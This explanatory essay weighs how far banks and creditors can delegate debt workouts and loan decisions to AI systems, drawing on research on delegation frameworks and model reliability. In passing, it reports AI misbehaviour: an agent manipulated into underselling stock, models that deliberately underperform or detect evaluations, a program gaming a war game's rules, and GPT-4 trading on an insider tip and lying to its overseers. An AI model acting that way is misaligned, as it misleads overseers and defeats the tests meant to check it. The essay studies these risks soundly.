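Suppose ten lenders are each owed €1 million by a firm worth €8 million if it continues and €5 million in liquidation. If they all accept 75 cents per euro, the firm survives and everyone gets more than the 50 cents that liquidation would bring. But if nine accept, the tenth can free ride by refusing and still collect the full €1 million. If three lenders do this, the firm owes €8.25 million, more than it is worth, and the deal collapses. The lenders could prevent free riding by agreeing in advance that any change needs everyone's consent, but then each of them could hold out for extra money.

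In the 1980s and 1990s the Bank of England dealt with this informally. Under the "London Approach", banks agreed to a standstill while a lead bank negotiated, and the Bank privately pressured any bank that did not cooperate. This worked while a few banks held most of a firm's debt, but not after investors began to trade such debts widely.

The platform would use better information and prices to help creditors reach a deal. Its tools would estimate what the firm is worth and what each creditor would get in court, and check whether proposed terms are unusual. Parties could also use an AI mediator similar to Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts a compromise, collects objections and revises the text. Those who joined early would pay lower fees and get better terms. A creditor could also agree to join only if enough others did, such as the holders of 80% of the debt.

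So far everyone remains free to refuse a deal, but contracts would commit them. A bond could state from the start that a particular tool on the platform will settle certain disputes, or a company could write this into its charter. In the 1990s the American scholars Alan Schwartz and Robert Rasmussen similarly proposed letting companies choose their bankruptcy procedure in advance.

Eidenmüller and Mayer admit that too few creditors may join, that some will trust a court more than a machine, and that Chapter 11 or something like it will have to remain as a backup. They note that if only one side has good negotiating software, that side can capture almost all the gains from a deal. They warn designers against sacrificing important parts of the existing process just to automate what can be automated.

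### Contracts that rewrite their own terms

Eventually, the platform might coordinate "self-driving contracts", in which AI fills gaps and adjusts terms. If steel prices rose by 20%, the AI could lower the instalments on the manufacturer's loan and extend its term. Eidenmüller and Mayer think this would work better than contracts that automatically cut a firm's debt at a fixed trigger, which they call "relatively blunt tools". With many small adjustments, a workout would become continuous, and the firm might never reach a crisis.

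A contract that automatically raises the interest rate as a firm's prospects worsen can help cause the predicted failure. One that becomes more generous whenever the firm does badly gives its owners the same assurance as a government that always pays for rescues. Lenders can reduce both problems by tying the terms to things the owners can't control, such as steel prices or demand across the industry. The late payment by the manufacturer's customer was only partly outside the owners' control, because they didn't cause the delay but did choose to depend on one buyer.

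### Does consent given in good times still bind?

Before a firm gets into trouble, neither side knows whether it will need a strict rule or regret it, and both can gain from cheaper credit. If such a rule lowers the interest rate on the manufacturer's €2.8 million loan by half a percentage point, the manufacturer saves €14,000 a year. Regret alone is a poor reason to release owners from the rule, because a lender wouldn't offer that discount to owners who could withdraw their consent as soon as the rule hurt them.

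People's consent to an automatic rule counts for less if they didn't understand it or had no real alternative. After the October crash, many traders were unhappy to discover that an exchange could close their positions without warning, according to Independent Reserve, a crypto exchange. Eidenmüller and Mayer expect competition to discourage platforms that favour one side, but they accept that a powerful investor could make its own platform a condition of lending. A small manufacturer with only one willing bank can't negotiate over that condition or borrow elsewhere, as a hedge fund can.

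Agreeing to a rule doesn't mean agreeing to its misapplication. The manufacturer's owners accepted a limit on its debts, but they never agreed that it could lose its loan because a false record wrongly showed it over that limit. Correcting the record wouldn't encourage anyone to be reckless. The bank could let an outside expert with no stake in the loan freeze the demand for repayment for 48 hours to check the disputed fact, but not waive the debt. Some borrowers would invent errors to gain two days. That delay could be ruinous on a crypto exchange, but it matters little for a loan that runs for years.

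### People who never agreed

The machinist at the manufacturer didn't sign the loan contract, so the owners' consent can't justify the rule's effect on her. She at least has a vote if a legislature bans rescues, but she has no comparable say over a rule in a company charter.

Eidenmüller and Mayer say that the platform would bind only creditors who choose to join, so people injured by a company could still use the ordinary courts. But an agreement among other creditors can reduce what those people recover. Suppose a firm has €3 million in assets and owes €4 million to unsecured lenders and €1 million to a woman hit by its lorry. If they share the assets in proportion to their claims, she gets €600,000. If the lenders' contracts automatically gave them first claim on the assets when sales began to fall, the lenders take all €3 million and she gets nothing. Courts in many countries can undo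 security that a firm grants shortly before it fails, but under a contract that adjusts itself every month, the lenders may get their security too early for that protection to apply.

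## How should delegation to more capable future systems be judged?

A bank considering a system far more capable than today's must decide how much evidence it needs before letting the system close a firm. For rare decisions, collecting that evidence may take longer than the system stays in use. Greater capability would answer some objections to delegation, leave others unchanged, and strengthen a few, above all the objection that the bank could become unable to manage without the system.

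### Agents that run a shop

Project Vend tested whether an AI agent could run a business. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, ran the test in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop that consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. It had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. According to The Decoder, the agent lost money, and employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

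In a second phase, the agent used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and got software to track customers. It also opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But The Decoder notes that the agent still made legal errors and could be manipulated.

Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from better models. It has since replaced those models, and newer ones may do better. Mistakes are also easy to correct in a shop, where an agent that sells a cube too cheaply on Monday can raise the price on Tuesday. A lender that wrongly calls in the steel-fittings manufacturer's €2.8 million loan can't correct the mistake that way.

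### Finding a fact without using it

A shop's accounts show how an agent's decisions turned out, but a bank that asks an agent to analyse a borrower mostly sees a memo, which can mislead even if it is accurate. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, tested whether language models that can find a fact in a company's filing also use it when making an investment judgement.

Liu and Liu inserted a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a debt limit or a settlement payment, into the filings of twelve US companies. They measured how much this raised a model's probability of recommending a sale, compared with inserting a neutral paragraph of the same length. In a filing of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the risk paragraph raised the probability by 3.2 percentage points. They then lengthened the filings with unrelated text. Somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, they could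 no longer distinguish the risk paragraph's effect from the neutral one's. Yet even at 128,000 tokens, the model stated the risk correctly for all twelve companies when asked.

Real disclosures gave the same result. The model found the relevant passage in all twenty complete annual reports, but deleting the passage made essentially no difference to its judgement.

More capable models did better, and the largest freely downloadable one still responded by 3.4 points when given the full-length filing. Liu and Liu conclude that greater capability postpones the problem but may not end it. Letting the model reason for longer didn't help. Having it summarise the filing in pieces was worse, because the summaries left out the risk. Placing a structured list of the relevant facts just before the decision helped, raising the effect at full length to 8.5 points. That is more than twice the effect in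 the short filing, so the model may be giving the fact too much weight. The paper is a very preliminary draft, and its results need replication.

If the manufacturer's file contains a letter from the late-paying customer promising to pay, the agent can quote it accurately when a loan officer asks. To learn whether the letter affected the recommendation, the officer has to remove it, rerun the analysis and compare the results. If the agent recommends "exit" both times, there may be a good reason, but she now knows that the accurate quotation was not evidence that the agent had weighed the letter.

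### Six criteria for a task

Danielsson and Uthemann propose six criteria for deciding where financial authorities should use AI. They apply them to tasks ranging from detecting fraud to handling a global crisis. The table gives their ratings for the failure of a small bank and of a large one, and adds the manufacturer's loan for comparison.

| Criterion | Small bank fails | Large bank fails | The manufacturer's loan |
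|---|---|---|---|
| Data: are there enough cases to learn from? | Limited | Rare | Limited |
| Mutability: can the rules change along the way? | Partly | Fully | Partly: creditors can agree new terms |
| Objectives: are they clear? | Clear | Complex | Clear for the bank, disputed beyond it |
| Authority: who may decide? | Mostly one body | Several bodies | The bank can call in the loan; a workout needs other creditors |
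| Responsibility: is it clear who answers for harm? | Mostly | Often not | Mostly: the bank |
| Consequences of a mistake | Moderate | Severe | Small for the bank, severe for the firm |

When a small bank fails, the authority knows what it wants to achieve, can mostly act alone and can tolerate a mistake. An AI system could compare many ways of winding up the bank and find the cheapest.

A large bank's failure brings in ministers, several regulators and sometimes foreign governments. They have conflicting aims and confidential information, and they may change the law partway through, as Switzerland did when Credit Suisse collapsed. Part of their job is to work out what the objective is. Danielsson and Uthemann also point to solutions that had to be invented under pressure, such as the Swedish central bank's division of failing banks into good and bad parts in 1992. They think a future AI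 that understood the people involved could be an invaluable adviser. But only political leaders have the legitimacy to redistribute resources on that scale.

Two people could fill in the manufacturer's column identically and still disagree about delegation, because one cares most about the clear responsibility and the other about the severe consequences. The bank's answer also depends on whether it counts the firm's losses as well as its own. Still, the table helps separate what a better system could change, such as how much it learns from limited data, from what it couldn't, such as the number of decision-makers.

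### Delegating only what someone can check

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's framework for delegation among people and AI agents. It lists eleven features of a task that should affect how it is delegated. The most important ones for a bank are how bad a failure would be, whether the result can be undone, and whether it can be verified.

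The central rule, "contract-first decomposition", is to delegate a task only if someone can check the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complicated to check, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part is checkable.

Much of the manufacturer's case can be divided into parts that people can verify. The customer can confirm whether it cancelled the order, anyone can recalculate what a longer repayment schedule would cost the bank, and a second valuer can check the estimate of what the machines would sell for. But however finely the bank divides the decision, nobody can verify the firm's chance of recovery before the bank has to act, and how much the workers' losses should count isn't a question of fact. Under the rule, an agent could therefore do most of the work on the file but couldn't decide what happens to the firm.

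The framework also ties an agent's authority to its record. A new agent might face a limit on the value of its transactions and need approval for each one, while one with a long, good record works with little supervision. If an agent's record suddenly worsens or it behaves strangely, an automatic "circuit breaker" cancels its permissions. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build up a good record by accepting only easy tasks. A bank should therefore give little weight to 5,000 routine renewals when it decides whether an agent may call in a large loan.

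Agents may also pass work to other agents, which makes it harder to trace who is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", set points where an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. At the manufacturer's bank, the obvious place for one is just before the demand goes out, because the bank can't easily take it back afterwards. The agent has no €3 million, so its acceptance of liability would mean little unless a supplier or insurer stood ready to pay.

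Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested this design on real decisions. Liu and Liu's results also expose a weakness in it. An agent can pass a check on every part of a task, including whether it found the customer's letter, and still reach a conclusion that ignores what it found. The bank would have to test the conclusion as well as the parts.

### Authority that follows the evidence

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats the degree of delegation as something an organisation should keep recalculating. The organisation has an AI recommendation and a "reference" recommendation from a process it has validated independently. It combines them:

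action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

If α is 0, the organisation ignores the AI, and if α is 1, it follows the AI completely. Dixon's policy chooses α in each period by weighing the expected gain against several costs, including the cost of review and of departing from the reference. It doesn't raise α just because the AI reports more confidence. One of the costs is Belief-at-Risk, a measure of how dangerous it is to rely on the AI under current beliefs:

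Belief-at-Risk = uncertainty × (1 + recent change in beliefs) × expected loss

Suppose the bank gives the manufacturer a 60% chance of recovery and would lose €0.8 million if the bank waited and the firm failed. Uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.97. The expected loss is €0.32 million, and beliefs haven't changed recently, so Belief-at-Risk is 0.31. If bad news then lowers the chance of recovery to 40%, Belief-at-Risk rises to 0.50 and the AI rightly loses authority.

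If the false record of a cancelled order leads the system to estimate the chance of recovery at only 1%, the expected loss rises to €0.79 million and the system's beliefs change sharply. But its uncertainty falls to 0.08, which lowers Belief-at-Risk to 0.12. The penalty for relying on the system therefore falls by more than half just when the system is confidently wrong. Dixon says other formulas could replace this one, and the policy also tracks how reliable the AI has been, but a bank would still need a separate check on its data.

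Dixon tested the policy on simulated investments, with 500 runs for each of four kinds of AI. The table gives average growth per year.

| Quality of the AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Compared with complete trust, the cautious policy lowers growth by 2.8 percentage points a year if the AI is perfect and raises it by 8.1 points if the AI is fragile. An investor who had to choose between the two, and knew the AI was either perfect or fragile, would need to be about 74% sure it was perfect before complete trust gave higher growth on average.

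Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler rules. The policy got the best governance score with three of the four kinds of AI, while a rule that quickly falls back on the reference did best when the AI was persistently poor. However, the score favours the policy because it penalises much the same things that the policy is built to avoid. On risk-adjusted investment returns, the policy's average rank was no better than that of a rule that trusts the AI whenever its confidence is high.

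An investor can put 30% of a fund into the AI's choices, but a bank can't expect a milder result from calling in only 30% of the manufacturer's loan, because the firm can't find €840,000 at short notice either. The bank could let the system decide 30% of its cases, but the system would then decide each firm's case entirely or not at all.

### Three answers for the manufacturer

Under all three frameworks, an agent may phone the customer and correct the record. The frameworks differ on who should decide whether to send the demand, and they differ most when the system has a good track record.

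If a system had made 5,000 good decisions on comparable loans, Dixon's policy would give it most of the authority, since the policy puts no decision off limits in principle. Tomašev and colleagues would also widen its permissions, but they would still want a person to explicitly confirm the demand because it is severe and irreversible. For Danielsson and Uthemann, the record would mainly improve the answer about data, while the bank, the suppliers and the workers would disagree about the objective as much as before.

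If a system started to fail in a downturn, Dixon's policy would reduce its authority as the evidence worsened, while a circuit breaker would cancel its permissions at once. Danielsson and Uthemann's criteria describe the task, so they offer no comparable way to respond to one system's recent mistakes.

Dixon's approach suits a bank that makes thousands of small loans and sees the results quickly. For the manufacturer, Google DeepMind's framework is the better guide, because a bank can recognise an irreversible step today without a long record of similar cases. But the framework would keep a person in charge of that step even if the system were better, and the person might make a worse decision.

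### How sure does the bank have to be?

Suppose a supplier claims that its new system makes half as many costly errors as the bank's staff. Human decisions cost €12,000 per case in errors on average. The system would cost €6,000 per case if the claim is true but €40,000 if it is false. If c is the probability that the claim is true, delegation pays when

6c + 40(1 − c) < 12, which means c > 82%.

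A bank that considers the claim 70% likely should therefore refuse to delegate, even though it thinks the supplier is probably right. Delegating would cost it €16,200 per case on average.

The threshold depends heavily on what happens if the claim is false. If the bank can spot a bad system early and limit the cost to €20,000 per case, 57% is enough. If errors could spread through the whole loan book and cost €100,000 per case, the bank needs 94%. A limited trial that the bank can stop is therefore easier to justify than full adoption. The costs must include the losses of the people affected, because a bank that counts only its own losses may find that a false claim costs it very little and delegate far too soon.

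At 70%, the bank has good reason to investigate further. A conclusive test would let it use the system if the claim was true and its staff if it was false. The average cost would fall from €12,000 to €7,800 per case. With 300 cases a year, the answer would be worth €1.26 million a year.

### 3,000 cases without a failure

The most natural test is to let the system decide many cases and count its serious errors. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives, for large n,

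p ≈ 3/n.

A hundred cases without a failure show only that the error rate is probably below 3%. To support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 1,000, the bank needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 4,700 cases in total.

A bank that calls in 300 loans a year would need ten years to collect 3,000 cases. By then the supplier would have replaced the model, and nobody can be sure how far an old version's record applies to a new one. If 30 similar banks each contributed 100 cases, they could collect that many in a year, but they would have to agree on what counts as an error and share their failures with competitors.

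Even 3,000 cases may provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones if they come in groups of ten that succeed or fail together, such as firms that supply the same industry. The bound then rises to 1%. Results on small loans may also be a poor guide to results on large ones. Worst of all, when a bank closes a viable firm, nobody sees the recovery the firm would have made, so a record with no visible failures may contain dozens of wrongful closures.

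More capable systems may also be harder to test. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which leading language models, in controlled settings, deliberately underperformed or recognised that they were being evaluated. If a system behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it will treat a real borrower.

A bank may not need 3,000 cases before it starts to delegate. Suppose the system makes a serious error in either 1 case in 1,000, as the supplier claims, or 1 in 100. A bank that considers the two rates equally likely would be 82% confident in the supplier's claim after about 170 cases without a serious error. A bank that starts with 20% confidence in the claim would need about 320 to get there. So few cases are enough only because the two rates are far apart. If the alternative were 1 error in 500, the first bank would need more than 1,500 cases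 without a serious error to be equally confident.

### Objections that a better system could answer

Some objections to delegation apply only to the flaws of current software. A more capable agent should misread fewer invoices and be harder to talk into a bad deal. It could give a bakery with four employees the attention that banks now reserve for large borrowers, and call late-paying customers itself. Liu and Liu's results suggest that it would also use more of what it reads, although a bank should test this on its own files. Anyone who opposes delegation only because systems make such mistakes should be ready to change their mind as the mistakes become rarer.

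Other objections don't depend on the system's abilities. With better forecasts, the bank would close fewer viable firms, but it still couldn't observe how a closed firm would have done. The system would still have no precedents to learn from in a new kind of crisis. Even if it explained its decisions perfectly, it could still have no money to compensate the manufacturer's suppliers, so greater ability alone wouldn't remove a responsibility gap where one exists.

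The hardest of these objections concerns authority. Tomašev and colleagues write that fully autonomous agents would have to be trusted with moral decisions, and that people may never permit this because current agents are so poor at them. That reason would disappear if agents became good at moral reasoning. But a stranger who walked into the bank would have no right to decide how much the machinist's job counts against the bank's money, however good her judgement was. A legislature might give a system that authority because its performance had improved, but the system wouldn't have it without the legislature's decision.

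### Problems that grow with capability

A system that is better at pursuing an objective is also better at exploiting flaws in it. Danielsson and Uthemann describe EURISKO, a 1980s program that beat human players in a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. Human admirals don't need a rule against doing this. The organisers changed the rules after each of the program's three victories, and eventually told its creator, Douglas Lenat, that he and his program were no longer welcome.

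A bank's instruction to "maximise recoveries" has similar gaps. A weak system might call in loans too early, while a stronger one might find that the bank recovers more by first offering the owners a small extension in return for a mortgage on their houses, and then calling in the loan. The bank could forbid this once it noticed, but a more capable system would find more tricks that the bank hadn't thought to forbid, and some would be harder to notice. Explicit rules don't always help, either. In one experiment that Danielsson and Uthemann describe, researchers told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip, and it traded on the tip and lied to its overseers.

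The better a system performs, the more an institution comes to depend on it. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that authorities can prevent this dependence by using AI only for advice. An AI adviser can present every choice as one between a sensible option and a disaster, which leaves the official little to decide. Eventually, the authority may be unable to do its job without the system. Officials would then find it too dangerous to switch off, even if they had stopped trusting it.

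The loss of human skill makes this worse. Tomašev and colleagues describe a paradox of automation in which people handle only the rare, difficult cases but no longer get the routine practice that would prepare them. Junior staff may never acquire the skill, because the system now does the simple work they used to learn from.

Lost skill can distort the bank's judgement of the system, as the earlier calculation shows. Suppose that after ten years without practice, the bank's staff make errors that cost €30,000 per case instead of €12,000. Delegation is now worthwhile if the bank is just 29% confident in the supplier's claim, down from 82%, although the system hasn't improved. The bank would be right to keep a system that cost €25,000 per case, more than twice what its staff's errors used to cost, because their errors would now cost more. Dixon's policy has the same weakness, since it assumes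 that the reference process is still sound when authority returns to it.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks the system could do. Reviewers could also write down their reasons and list how a decision might fail. Juniors could get cases slightly beyond their ability. If the bank reserved 30 of its 300 yearly cases for staff, and the supplier's claim was true, the extra errors would cost €180,000 a year. A second system from another supplier might be a cheaper fallback, but it could share the first one's faults, and staff wouldn't learn to recognise those faults by using it.

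### The wrong of refusing a better decider

The 30 firms whose cases the bank reserves for its staff could reasonably complain, because the bank knows of a better way to decide their future and has chosen not to use it.

The strongest argument against caution is that keeping people in charge can do more harm. Suppose trials have shown that, of every 100 viable firms, the system wrongly closes 5 and the bank's staff wrongly close 10. If the bank decides on 200 viable firms a year, keeping its staff in charge closes ten more of them every year. If each firm has 120 employees, 1,200 people a year lose jobs that the bank could have saved. The harm is just as great even though nobody can say which ten firms they are. A lender that owes its borrowers reasonable care can't ignore a proven and affordable way to halve its worst mistakes.

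Defenders of this view can also object to the standard of proof. No bank has shown that its credit committee makes fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000 cases, so requiring this only of machines exempts the committee from the same test. If the supplier's claim is true, a ten-year trial in which staff keep making the decisions would also cost €18 million in avoidable errors. The 82% threshold is fairer because it counts human errors too.

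Someone who values a human decision for its own sake has to explain why it is worth 1,200 jobs a year. People may deserve a hearing, but a loan officer can hear the owner and give the system any new facts. The bank has no right to trade the workers' losses against its own, but that applies equally to decisions made by its staff.

The best reply is that a system has been proven only in the version tested and under the conditions of the trial. The bank can accept a duty to use the better decision-maker and still keep the ability to notice when the system is no longer better. If it reserved a tenth of cases for staff, it would wrongly close about one extra viable firm a year. If the system deteriorated and closed 40 of every 100 viable firms, it would close 80 a year, while staff who had kept their skills would close 20. The reserve would be justified if it prevented one such year in every sixty.
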